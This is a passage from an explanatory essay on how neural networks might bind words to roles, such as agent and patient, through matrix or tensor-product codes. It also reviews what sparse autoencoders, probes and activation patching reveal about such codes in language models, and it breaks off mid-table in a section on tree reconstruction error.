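A biologist might reply that evolution installs the related nodes together. Lormand imagines an insect with only four thoughts: that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. Four innate nodes would be enough, and natural selection could explain why every such insect has all four. Lormand answers that people have vast numbers of thoughts, which vary from person to person, so they can't all be innate.

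Training could give a language model a separate feature for each role, as evolution does for the insect. Dogs appear in text both biting and being bitten, so a model could learn "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" from separate examples. This explanation works well for common words, but it is much weaker for a word that appeared only once or twice in training, and it fails for one invented in the prompt. If a model is given "The flurg bit the man" and can then interpret "The man bit the flurg", it can't be relying on a separately learned feature for "flurg as patient".

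The philosopher Gareth Evans used a similar test to distinguish two ways of knowing a language. His toy language, as Russin and colleagues describe it, has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while another learned the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Both understand all hundred sentences, so their behaviour on those sentences doesn't distinguish them. But if both then learn one sentence with a new name, only the second speaker can be expected to understand that name with the other nine predicates.

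Role–filler pairs can likewise be atomic or systematic. In an atomic code, the model represents each pair separately, with nothing connecting pairs that share a filler or a role. In a systematic code, it builds every pair from its filler and role in the same way. For 10,000 nouns and two roles, an atomic code has 20,000 unrelated pieces, while a systematic one has 10,000 fillers, two roles and a rule for combining them.

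McCoy and colleagues object to the atomic account on both grounds, citing the number of features and tests on combinations of word and position withheld from their analysis. The argument from size depends heavily on what counts as a position. It is weak for agent and patient, since 20,000 features, or even 100,000, are not many by current standards. But giving each of 50,000 words a feature for each of a thousand places in a text would take 50 million features, more than the largest dictionary mentioned above. The number needed for whole events is plainly prohibitive. The objection that atomic pairs are unrelated doesn't depend on these counts. It proves less, because some models may really be unsystematic, at least for some words. People aren't perfectly systematic either, as Fodor and Pylyshyn admit for idioms such as "kicked the bucket". But this second objection is safer, and it leads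 to a prediction that experiments can check.

You can't tell whether a code is atomic by counting its directions. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a code in which a single matrix A turns each filler's direction v into a second direction, Av, for its other role. A search for features would find 20,000 directions for 10,000 nouns, just as in the atomic case, but anyone who knew A could compute half of them from the other half.

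A shared rule of this kind makes the pairs systematic, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity between two events. Suppose a dog and a cat each bite one of two victims, a man and a bird. If agents keep their own directions and the rule applies A to the patients' directions, the sum is dog + A man + cat + A bird whether the dog bit the man or the bird. Numbering the events removes this ambiguity but doesn't relate the pairs. A code that handles several events and new words therefore has to keep the events separate and relate the pairs.

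Not every shared rule works. Adding one fixed "agent" vector to every agent and one fixed "patient" vector to every patient would relate the pairs, but like the constant marker described earlier, it would leave even a single event ambiguous.

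## How can one vector record which filler has which role?

To record who did what, a role has to change each filler differently, but by a general rule. Multiplication can do this, and most proposed codes for binding use some form of it.

### Binding with matrices

The simplest method gives each role a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. If x is the agent and y the patient, the state is

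r = Ax + By

Wattenberg and Viégas call this additive matrix binding. For example, let dog be (1, 0, 0, 0) and man (0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose A leaves a vector as it is and B moves its first two entries to the last two places. Leaving out the verb, which could have a third matrix, gives

dog bites man: (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

man bites dog: (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

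Subtracting one state from the other shows when a swap makes a difference:

(Ax + By) − (Ay + Bx) = (A − B)(x − y)

The states differ unless the matrix A − B maps the difference between dog and man to zero. If A equals B, that happens for every pair of fillers, and the code is no better than plain addition. The earlier method of counting the agent twice is also matrix binding, with an A that doubles every entry and a B that changes nothing.

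A real code need not give each role its own entries, as the example does. If A and B are random rotations of a space with thousands of dimensions, they turn the direction v for "dog" into two directions, Av and Bv, that are nearly at right angles. The inner product of the summed vector with Av then gives roughly the strength of "dog" as agent. This adds cross-talk, because there are now twice as many directions to keep apart. Wattenberg and Viégas expect this to matter most for long lists, where every position needs its own matrix.

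Exact recovery is harder because it means working out several fillers from one vector. It is possible for arbitrary fillers only if they vary in few enough dimensions that the roles don't overlap. For example, if fillers vary in 500 dimensions, an activation with 4,096 entries has room for eight roles, which need 4,000 dimensions, but not for nine, which need 4,500. With nine or more, recovery depends on few features being active at once.

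### Binding with tensor products

Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique prompted a different code. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives the roles vectors too, and binds a filler f to a role r by multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r. The result is a grid of numbers, the tensor product f ⊗ r. A whole structure is the sum of these grids:

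f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Suppose dog is (1, 0), man is (0, 1), agent is (1, 1) and patient is (1, −1). Each cell of this table gives the two rows of a grid.

| Sentence | Agent's grid | Patient's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | (1, 1), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (1, −1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) |
| man bites dog | (0, 0), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (0, 0) | (1, −1), (1, 1) |

Taking the inner product of each row of the sum with (1/2, 1/2) gives the vector for the agent. For "dog bites man" the results are 1 and 0, which make up the vector for dog. For "man bites dog" they are 0 and 1, the vector for man. Using (1/2, −1/2) gives the vector for the patient.

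Smolensky calls this operation unbinding. The vector (1/2, 1/2) works because its inner product is 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role, so it keeps the agent's filler and cancels the patient's. Such a vector exists for every role in a structure if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky proved that recovery is then exact if each role has only one filler. Linear independence requires the role vectors to have at least as many entries as there are roles in use. The fillers don't have to be independent, so 10,000 nouns could each have their own filler vector with a few hundred entries.

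The role vectors don't have to be at right angles either. If agent is (1, 0) and patient is (1, 1), the vector (1, −1) recovers the agent's filler exactly. A reader who doesn't know that vector might use the agent's own vector, (1, 0), and get dog + man, with the wrong filler as strong as the right one.

If there are more roles than entries in each role vector, the fillers generally can't be recovered exactly, but accuracy declines gradually. Smolensky calculated how many random roles a structure can use before the intrusions from wrong fillers add up to the size of the right one. This number grows with the square root of the number of entries and is about 13 for vectors with 100 entries. The estimate is pessimistic because it ignores that positive and negative errors partly cancel.

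Many older designs are special cases. With the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the grid has a separate column for each role. If each filler vector also has only one nonzero entry, in a position no other filler uses, then each entry of the grid stands for one filler in one role, like the role-specific features of the last section. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, received its input this way, with a separate unit for every letter in each of seven positions.

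### Nested structures and fixed widths

In "The cat saw the dog bite the man", what the cat saw is itself an event. The code for that event is a grid of numbers, so binding it to a role in the larger event gives a three-dimensional block, with terms such as dog ⊗ agent ⊗ thing-seen. If filler vectors have 100 entries and role vectors have 10, a simple event takes 1,000 numbers, an event inside an event takes 10,000, and another level takes 100,000.

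Smolensky also describes a version that gives every position in a tree its own role vector. A single matrix can then extract a whole branch, for example by turning "agent of the thing seen" into "agent" and removing everything outside that branch. But trees of unlimited depth require infinitely many independent role vectors, so the vector for the whole tree must be infinitely long.

Matrix binding avoids this growth by applying its matrices repeatedly. If B now marks the thing seen as well as the patient, the sentence about the cat becomes

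A cat + B(A dog + B man) = A cat + BA dog + BB man

This vector has no more entries than the vector for "cat". The order of multiplication matters for most matrices, so BA can mark the agent of the thing seen, while AB marks a different role. But all levels of the structure now share one space, and deeper structures bring more cross-talk.

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, keeps the width fixed by compressing the tensor product. His method, circular convolution, sorts the n² products of two vectors' entries into n groups and sums each group. For instance, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have nine products, which convolution sums in three groups of three to give (5, 6, 1). To get a filler back, one reverses the order of all but the first entry of the role's vector, then convolves this reordered vector with the result. For long vectors with random entries averaging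 zero, this returns the filler plus noise. The system therefore also needs a clean-up memory, which stores all known vectors and returns the closest match.

Plate tested this with vectors of 512 entries. Extracting the agent of "Mark ate the fish" gave a vector whose similarity to Mark was 0.62, against 0.47 for John, the closest wrong answer. John scored that high partly because the vectors for Mark and John both include a component for "person". The margin was narrower for the nested sentence "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". When Plate extracted the eater in one step, the similarity was 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for the runner-up. Cleaning up the inner event first made the result more reliable, but this works only if that event is already in the clean-up memory.

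The code also distinguished sentences with reversed roles. "John saw the fish" had a similarity of 0.33 to "The fish saw John", compared with 0.71 to "John saw Mark", which has the same agent.

Plate estimates the width needed to identify k stored pairs, given m known items and a probability q of any error, as

n ≈ 4.5(k + 0.7) ln(m / 30q⁴)

For three pairs, 1,000 items and a 1% chance of error, the vector needs about 365 entries. Doubling the number of pairs to six raises this to about 660, while keeping three pairs and increasing the number of items to 100,000 raises it only to about 440. The required width therefore depends much more on the number of pairs than on the number of items.

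Convolution also gives the same result in either order, so the agent of an object can look the same as the object of an agent. Giving each verb its own role vectors removes most of this ambiguity. Some can remain when an event contains another event of the same kind, but shuffling the entries of one vector before convolving removes that too.

There are many other fixed-width codes, collectively called vector symbolic architectures. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020), in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*, study one that uses long random vectors of 1s and −1s and binds two of them by multiplying matching entries. Each vector is its own inverse, so multiplying a bound pair by one of its vectors recovers the other exactly, and only the other pairs in the sum add noise. Accuracy also depends on the decoder. For plain sums of features, Frady and colleagues found that solving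 for all the strengths together is almost perfectly accurate if few features are active. With too many, this method fails abruptly, while reading one feature at a time with inner products gets worse gradually. Bound pairs are also terms in a sum, so some of the noise in these codes may come from simple decoders.

### What do these codes have in common?

Matrix binding is a tensor product followed by one more matrix. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the tensor product is a grid with the agent x in its first column and the patient y in its second. Write the columns one after the other as a single long vector, and let W be the matrix made by putting A and B side by side. Then

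W(x, y) = Ax + By

Conversely, applying any matrix W to f ⊗ r written out as a vector gives f multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the role. For the roles (1, 1) and (1, −1), those matrices are W₁ + W₂ for the agent and W₁ − W₂ for the patient, where W₁ and W₂ are the parts of W that act on the two columns. Circular convolution uses a W that adds up diagonals of the grid, while multiplying matching entries uses one that keeps only the main diagonal. These codes differ in how far W compresses the grid and what is lost as a result.

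All of these representations are still sums of the form Σ aᵢvᵢ, but each direction now stands for a filler in a role. Binding adds a formula for computing each direction from its filler and role, which is why Zhang and McCoy present tensor products as an extension of the linear representation hypothesis.

The formula also predicts how the directions relate to each other. Before any compression,

(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′)(r · r′)

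The agent and patient roles in the worked example are at right angles, so "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" are too. Someone comparing only those two directions would see no connection, so a search can end up with echo features, which are several directions for one concept. Comparing them with other fillers shows the connection, because "dog as agent" is as similar to "wolf as agent" as "dog as patient" is to "wolf as patient".

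A code can count as matrix binding without being systematic. If every noun has its own entry in the filler vectors, a role's matrix can send each noun to any direction, so even 20,000 unrelated directions for 10,000 nouns in two roles would count as matrix binding. Using a matrix for each role constrains the code only if the filler vectors have fewer dimensions than there are fillers. If the 10,000 nouns have vectors in 500 dimensions, where a role's matrix sends 500 nouns with linearly independent vectors determines where it sends the other 9,500.

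### Do two events still get confused?

Tensor products don't remove the ambiguity between two events. For the dog that bites a man and the cat that bites a bird, the sum of bound pairs is

(dog + cat) ⊗ agent + (man + bird) ⊗ patient

Unbinding the agent role returns dog + cat, and nothing connects either animal to its victim. Smolensky noticed the same problem with pairs of letters, where ab together with cd has the same code as ad together with cb.

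One of Smolensky's solutions is to define a role by what else is in the structure. The dog's role becomes "acts on the man", and the code for the two bites becomes

dog ⊗ man + cat ⊗ bird

This differs from dog ⊗ bird + cat ⊗ man, and swapping a biter with its victim also changes the grid. If the verbs can vary, each event needs a triple product such as bites ⊗ dog ⊗ man, which takes a million numbers if each vector has 100 entries. Each triple represents a whole event, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's features do, but a network that builds the triples from shared vectors doesn't have to learn 500 billion of them separately.

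It is cheaper to give each event a label, e₁ or e₂, and bind that as well:

e₁ ⊗ (dog ⊗ agent + man ⊗ patient) + e₂ ⊗ (cat ⊗ agent + bird ⊗ patient)

If filler vectors have 100 entries and role and label vectors have 10 each, ten events fit into 10,000 numbers. To find out whom the dog bit, we first unbind "dog" and "agent" together, which returns the label e₁, and then unbind e₁ and "patient", which returns "man". The first step is exact only if the filler vectors in use are independent too.

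The labels can also be matrices. If E₁ and E₂ label the events and A labels the role, the dog's term becomes E₁A dog and the cat's becomes E₂A cat. Ten event matrices and five role matrices are then enough to label all 50 combinations of event and role. Frady and colleagues describe a fixed-width version called "protected sums", which multiplies each object's vector by its own random label before adding. Plate suggests the same method for representing a red circle and a blue triangle together.

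The same two bites can still be encoded in two ways, but this matters less than it did with separate numbered features. Removing the label from any event leaves the same vector for "dog as agent", so whatever a network has learned about that vector applies to every event. The labels serve the same purpose as the binding identifiers that tokens can share, except that here everything is in one vector.

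### Could a transformer compute these codes?

Attention comes close to matrix binding. Each layer runs several copies of attention in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Suppose that at the full stop one head attends to the agent and another to the patient. Each head multiplies what it reads by its own matrices and adds the result to the activation z that is already there:

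z + A(agent) + B(patient)

Wattenberg and Viégas point out this similarity and its limits. A transformer also has nonlinear steps, and a single head passes on only a small part of a token's activation. Nothing guarantees that the matrices of different heads produce well-separated directions.

A single head can easily fail. Suppose the activations at the two nouns are dog + a and man + b, where a and b mark agent and patient, and the head attends to both equally. With V as the head's matrix, its output is proportional to

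V(dog + a) + V(man + b) = V(man + a) + V(dog + b)

This is the constant-marker problem again. The model could avoid it by attending to the two nouns unequally, by using several heads, or by using the nonlinear part of an earlier layer to combine "dog" with its marker before attention adds anything up.

Wattenberg and Viégas consider tensor products a less obvious match for current architectures. For attention, the match is closer than that suggests, because attention already multiplies each token's value by a weight. Suppose two heads use the same matrix V. The first gives weights of 0.9 to the agent and 0.1 to the patient, and the second does the reverse. Side by side, the two outputs are

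V(agent) ⊗ (0.9, 0.1) + V(patient) ⊗ (0.1, 0.9)

This is exactly a tensor product representation, with the attention weights as role vectors. The role vectors are linearly independent, so both values can be recovered. If both heads gave both nouns a weight of 0.5, the two role vectors would be identical, and it would be impossible to tell which noun had which role.

So a transformer can compute such a code in one layer, provided that the input to that layer already marks which noun is the agent. In "The man was bitten by the dog", earlier layers have to use the grammar to identify the dog as the agent, because a binding code only records the roles.

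Researchers have mostly studied whether trained models use these codes by fitting the codes to activations. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) fitted tensor products followed by a matrix to the states of networks that read a sequence of digits one at a time and then repeated it. When the fitted code replaced the true state, the rest of the network still gave the right output more than 99% of the time. In the best-fitting code, each digit's role was its position counted from both ends. For four sentence encoders of that period, however, a code that gave every word the same role did nearly as well as codes that gave words different roles.

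Zhang and McCoy fitted such codes to newer models, using sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef". The codes accounted for over 60% of the variation in the activation at the full stop in three language models, and over 90% in three models built to produce sentence embeddings. These results are evidence for a sum of word–role pairs, but by themselves they don't establish that the pairs follow a shared rule. In the codes that Zhang and McCoy fitted for their experiments on editing activations, fillers had 128 dimensions and roles had 4, while the sentences used only 82 different words in three roles. With that many dimensions, the codes could give every pair an unrelated direction. Predicting pairs left out of the fitting is a better test, and in an exploratory experiment their codes did generalise to such pairs.

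Even a perfect fit would describe the state without explaining how the model produced it. To show that a transformer binds with matrices, researchers would have to find the attention heads that bring in the agent and the patient and check that those heads' own matrices predict the directions in the fitted code.

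## What do feature-finding tools report when a model binds?

SAE training uses no information about roles. If a model binds fillers to roles, the latents the SAE learns depend on how the model encodes those bindings, and for simple encodings we can work out the latents in advance.

### Two latents for one concept

Wattenberg and Viégas begin with m concepts, each with a random direction v. They imagine vectors in which every concept is present with probability 1/m, so that a vector contains one concept on average. A good SAE should recover the m directions from a large sample. They then combine two such vectors, x and y, using a random rotation A:

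z = x + Ay

If x holds the agent and y the patient, "dog bites man" is encoded as v_dog + A v_man, ignoring the verb. Every z is a sum of a few directions from v₁, …, vₘ, Av₁, …, Avₘ. These sums are statistically almost the same as data with 2m unrelated concepts, so the SAE should return 2m latents. The two latents for "dog" are echo features, and a code with three roles would produce three for each concept.

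An SAE could save space by using one latent for both roles, with a direction halfway between v and Av. Since v and Av are nearly at right angles, the latent can reconstruct either one only as (v + Av)/2, which leaves half of the squared length in the error. The errors for the two roles are (v − Av)/2 and (Av − v)/2. The feature list is the same for both roles, and only the reconstruction error shows which role the dog has.

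Training penalises such errors, so an SAE with enough latents should keep the two directions apart, but one with too few may merge them or drop the rarer one. The analyst's choice of the number of latents can therefore affect whether a feature list distinguishes roles.

### Combinations that an SAE never finds

If a model binds two concepts by multiplying their vectors, as in dog ⊗ man, every pair of concepts can have its own direction, so m concepts give up to m² directions. For 10,000 concepts, that is up to 100 million directions, compared with 20,000 for the matrix code. If the model instead binds each concept to one of two fixed role vectors, there are 2m directions, the same number as for the matrix code.

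Products also make more directions active at once. Ten concepts in x and ten in y produce 20 active directions with the matrix code but 100 with products. In some of their SAEs, He and colleagues aimed for only 80 active latents per token.

Many of the m² combinations are also very rare. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture". If each concept occurs independently in one of every 10,000 tokens, a billion tokens contain each concept 100,000 times but the combination only ten times. An SAE may never learn a latent for the combination. Wattenberg and Viégas call information that standard methods miss "dark matter". The model can still represent rare combinations, because it can compute their directions from the two concepts.

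Identifiers could also be hard to find because the one for Alice may be a different vector in every text, so that no single direction has a stable meaning for a latent to capture. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on the differences between tokens' activations, which might reveal relations that neither activation shows alone.

Some published latents look like the products of a multiplying code. A 2023 dictionary had one latent for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but apparently none for English prepositions in general. However, SAEs can create such combinations themselves, as *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* shows with artificial data about colours and shapes.

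The training penalty on activity helps explain why a tool may learn a latent for a combination of features. Suppose "blue" and "square" have directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate latents then have a total activity of 2, while a single latent for blue squares, pointing along the sum, has an activity of only √2, or about 1.41. If blue squares are common enough, the combined latent reduces the penalty even though the data is a plain sum. A latent for a combination is therefore weak evidence that the model multiplied the features.

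### Predicting a behaviour and changing it

Echo features could also mislead someone who wants to change what a model does. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to each activation:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

Let v be the direction for toxic content. In "You idiot.", the activation at "idiot" contains v, and the activation at the full stop contains Av. A probe trained only on full stops would learn Av, while one trained on all tokens might learn v + Av. Both probes could predict toxicity well.

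Suppose each unit of v in the current activation raises the model's tendency to write something toxic next by 3, while each unit of Av raises it by 1. An engineer who trusts the full-stop probe might subtract Av from every activation. This lowers the tendency from 1 to 0 at the full stop, but only from 3 to 2 at "idiot", where the toxic content is stored along v. The most effective change of length 1 is to subtract along 3v + Av, which lowers the tendency by √10, or about 3.2, compared with 1 for the probe's direction.

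Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the best vector for predicting a behaviour differs from the best vector for steering it. They cite several studies that found such a difference, but they present their explanation as speculative. A simpler explanation is that a probe may rely on a property that merely accompanies the behaviour. Overlap between features is also enough to cause the discrepancy, because the best vector for reading a feature then differs from the direction along which the model writes it. For vision networks, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) estimates separate directions for reading and writing a concept, much as an SAE has separate encoder and decoder directions.

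A gap between prediction and control is therefore not evidence of echo features by itself. If echo features explain the gap, probes trained at the insult and at the next token will find different directions, and the same matrix A will relate such pairs of directions for other properties too.

### A small transformer with a known code

Researchers can check what an SAE returns when they already know how a model binds. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* does this with a two-layer transformer that answers questions about invented facts, like "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." *Investigating Relational Composition*, a project member's write-up, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, each with an entity, a relation and an answer, followed by a comma. It then gives a relation and an entity, and the model always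 supplies the correct answer.

At each comma, one attention head writes an "address" for the fact and another writes the answer. The address is almost exactly the sum of a constant vector, a vector for the entity and a vector for the relation, which together explain 99.8% of the variation between addresses. The second layer finds the comma whose address matches the question and copies its answer. When the researchers moved that address to a different fact and corrupted the original, the model gave the other fact's answer.

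They then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, eight of them active at a time. For each item, they found the latent that identified it best and calculated that latent's F1 score. F1 combines the share of the item's occurrences that the latent catches with the share of the latent's activations that are correct, and its maximum is 1. After the first layer, latents for the answers averaged 0.958, but latents for whole addresses averaged only 0.195, although a linear probe identified the address every time.

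The low score for whole addresses is weaker evidence against the SAE than it seems, because the model builds addresses by addition, and a good SAE should therefore find separate latents for entities and relations. If the 1,000 addresses combine 100 entities with ten relations, a latent that responded perfectly to one entity would activate on every address containing it. Only a tenth of those activations would be for a particular address, so the latent's F1 score for that address would be 0.18.

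The scores for those separate parts are better evidence of a problem. At the head that writes the address, the best latents averaged 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations, where an ideal dictionary would score 1. The model still answered perfectly when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation, so the information was still there, but it was spread over latents that didn't match the variables the model used. The write-up therefore doesn't call this a full case of dark matter.

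In large language models, latents can sometimes separate an entity from a relation well enough to control the answer. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped latents that were active together into components for countries and for relations. In one example, switching off the China component and amplifying the Nigeria component changed the model's answer about a capital to "Abuja". Replacing "capital" with "language" produced "Chinese", and making both changes produced "English". This is good evidence that the two components combine as expected. But the example doesn't test binding, because a plain list of one country and one relation is unambiguous.

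### Building an SAE from a tensor product

Zhang and McCoy worked in the opposite direction, starting from tensor product codes they had fitted to models and calculating what probes, SAEs and edits to activations should look like if the codes were right. Their 29,645 sentences combined 77 occupations as subjects, five verbs and the same 77 occupations as objects.

Zhang and McCoy derived an SAE with 159 latents from each code. By design, each of the 77 nouns has two latents, one as subject and one as object, and each of the five verbs has one. To calculate a latent's strength, the SAE approximately reverses the code's final matrix, unbinds one role and takes the inner product with one word's vector. They compared this SAE with one trained in the usual way and one trained with labels for the same 159 word–role pairs.

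In the table, "fit" is the share of the variation in activations that the code predicts from the three words. Each remaining cell gives the share of that variation an SAE reproduces, followed by its "feature quality". Feature quality is the probability that a latent is more active on a sentence containing its word–role pair than on one that doesn't contain it, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Fit | Usual SAE | SAE with labels | SAE derived from the code |
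|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.94 | 0.980, 72.52% | 0.968, 99.99% | 0.929, 99.77% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 0.989, 92.63% | 0.987, 97.26% | 0.968, 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 0.979, 80.84% | 0.965, 99.40% | 0.916, 99.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.971, 94.11% | 0.998, 99.78% | 0.993, 94.92% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.984, 93.97% | 0.989, 99.85% | 0.982, 99.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 0.990, 97.94% | 0.991, 99.45% | 0.985, 99.92% |

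The first three are embedding models and the others are language models. The derived SAEs do nearly as well as the trained ones, but the scores are weaker evidence for a tensor product than they seem. An SAE receives the activation it has to rebuild and can adjust the strength of every latent, while the fitted code has only the three words. The derived SAE for Qwen3-8B can therefore reproduce 99% of the variation even though the code behind it predicts only 71%.

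Feature quality hardly tests whether a latent distinguishes roles. Suppose a latent responds equally to "actor" as subject and as object, and we score it on "actor as subject". Among sentences with a different subject, only about one in 77 has the actor as object. The latent responds as strongly to those as to sentences with the actor as subject, but less strongly to all the others, so its quality is about 99.4%. None of the usual SAEs scored that high. Their latents may still be role-specific, but we can't tell from these scores. The usual SAEs for the three language models also had 64 or 128 active latents for sentences that differ in only three words, which is far from one latent per word and role.

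The probes are better evidence. Subjects and objects come from the same 77 nouns, so if an activation didn't record roles, a probe for the subject could only guess between the sentence's two nouns. For ModernBERT, trained probes identified the subject 99.3% of the time and the object 96.5% of the time, while probes calculated from the code were right 89.6% and 91.5% of the time. For EmbeddingGemma, all four figures were at least 99.8%. The embeddings therefore distinguish the roles, whether or not an SAE's latents do.

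To test whether language models use this information, Zhang and McCoy gave them prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". In ordinary activation patching, researchers replace an activation with the one from a matching prompt about, say, a linguist, and check whether the answer changes to "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the replacement by adding the difference between the code's vectors for "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject" to the original activation. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.9998 across layers and tokens in all three language models.

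This is strong evidence that changing the subject shifts the activation by a predictable amount, but 77 unrelated vectors for subjects could predict that shift too.

Evidence for a shared rule has to come from pairs left out of the fitting. Zhang and McCoy removed all sentences with any of seven nouns as subject or any of seven others as object, fitted the code to the rest, and tested it on the removed sentences. For the three embedding models, the average fit fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. If the code had captured nothing about the missing pairs, the fit should have fallen much further, since the two nouns probably account for most of the differences between sentences. The same kind of test gave mixed results in small networks that copy or reverse digit sequences. When the fitted code replaced the true state, the simplest networks still produced every sequence correctly, but one of the others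 produced only 82% correctly.

The held-out test didn't include the language models. In every sentence, the subject is the agent and the second word, so a code for positions would fit as well as a code for agents and patients. Zhang and McCoy supplied the roles themselves, so the method couldn't reveal a role they hadn't thought of.

### Is a yellow shovel still a shovel?

If latents behaved like items in a bag, adding "yellow" to "shovel" would add some latents and remove none. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) by comparing "This is a shovel." with "This is a yellow shovel." and versions with up to five adjectives. They used 200 such series and looked only at the latents active at the noun. The models ranged from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

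Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents were inactive in the longer phrase. The share rose with more adjectives, though the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. The share also tended to rise with depth, and for a single adjective it levelled off at about 50% in later layers.

SAEs don't have to behave this way. Bolik and colleagues also trained them on artificial activations, made by adding known directions. When an SAE had enough latents, those active for two features together largely matched the union of those active for each feature alone. One common SAE design fixes the number of active latents, so each new one displaces another. The SAEs for GPT-2 Small had this design, which partly explains the losses there but not those in the other models.

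Bolik and colleagues considered two explanations for these losses. The first is that overlapping directions might push some latents below their thresholds. Adding random latents' directions to the activations caused losses of a similar size in some layers, but it didn't reproduce the increase with depth. The second is that a specific latent such as "yellow tools" might replace a general one such as "tools". Researchers call this absorption. SAEs trained with a method that reduces absorption showed much the same losses, although they were trained on different models from the other SAEs.

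In the smallest Gemma model, up to about 60% of the lost latents in the middle layers had been active earlier in the computation, usually at the noun itself. At the point of loss, most were close to their thresholds and not strongly suppressed. So a missing latent often doesn't mean the model has discarded the information.

It's also unclear how many of the lost latents had to do with shovels. In the short sentence, the noun comes directly after "a". A latent for "noun right after an article" should switch off when "yellow" comes between them, which would fit with the first adjective having the largest effect. Changing the words before the noun in ways that don't describe the shovel would help separate such effects from changes in meaning.

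Even so, the results show that the list for a phrase is not just the combined lists for its words. They don't show whether lists distinguish roles, because a yellow shovel involves one object and one property, with nothing to swap. To distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", lists must differ from the combined word lists, but they can also differ for reasons unrelated to roles.

One response to such findings is to let the SAE's decoder multiply latents, as Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) do in *PolySAE*. However, the product of "dog" and "man" is still the same in either order.

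### Are there echo features in real dictionaries?

No published study seems to have systematically searched a large language model's dictionary for echo features. Wattenberg and Viégas point to a 2024 report of many latents that each stand for a predicted next token. A latent for "the next word will be 'dog'" and one for "this word is 'dog'" could be echoes, or they could be unrelated latents that involve the same word. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs* also found concepts in vision networks that share a name but have different directions. Echoes would produce this result, but so would names vague enough to cover more than one concept.

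Looking for latents that are active together is unlikely to help. A dog is rarely both the agent and the patient of the same event, so "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" should seldom be active at once. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did find clusters of latents that are active together in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b, especially with small SAEs. Comparing the directions of the two dog latents also fails, because they can be at right angles.

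Wattenberg and Viégas propose a better test, looking for a single matrix that maps many latents to their suspected partners. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, some matrix will map any 4,096 linearly independent directions to any partners, so a perfect fit to 2,000 pairs would not be evidence of a shared rule. Researchers would have to fit the matrix to some of the pairs and check whether it predicts the rest, then repeat the test with the partners shuffled. If the matrix predicts the held-out partners only when the pairs are unshuffled, it probably reflects a rule that the model uses. Analysts could then also use it to group thousands of apparently separate latents by concept and role.

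## How can one measure whether a representation is compositional or relational?

Searching for a shared matrix tests for one kind of binding. Researchers have also proposed general measures of how a representation depends on its parts. Most of these measure whether a representation is compositional, not whether it records who did what to whom.

A representation is compositional if a fixed rule rebuilds it from its parts. It is relational if it depends on the arrangement of those parts. The traditional principle of compositionality doesn't separate these properties. As Russin and colleagues state it, the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. A sum of word vectors is perfectly compositional, since adding the vectors always rebuilds it, but it isn't relational.

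A representation can also be relational without being compositional. Suppose a network gives every sentence its own random vector. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" then have different vectors, but nobody could work out either one from the vectors of other sentences. The speaker of Evans's toy language who learned a hundred sentences one by one is in a similar position. Binding codes such as Ax + By are both relational and compositional.

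### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, measures compositionality by trying to rebuild a network's vectors. The analyst supplies a tree for each input, which shows how its parts combine, along with a distance δ and a composition rule, written *. Each basic part i gets one free vector ηᵢ, and the rule builds everything else:

f̂(part i) = ηᵢ, and f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) * f̂(d′)

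Here ⟨d, d′⟩ is the tree that joins d and d′. A computer searches for the part vectors that bring the rebuilt vectors as close as possible to the network's own vectors f(x). The tree reconstruction error (TRE) is the average distance that remains:

TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ))

It is zero exactly when the rule reproduces every vector, so a low error means a compositional representation.

The table applies this to two codes for who bites whom, leaving out the verb. The plain sum uses (1, 0, 0, 0) for dog and (0, 1, 0, 0) for man. The matrix code, from the section on binding, moves the patient's entries to the last two places. The last column shows the best reconstruction of the matrix code that addition can produce.

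| Sentence | Plain sum | Matrix code | Matrix code rebuilt by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
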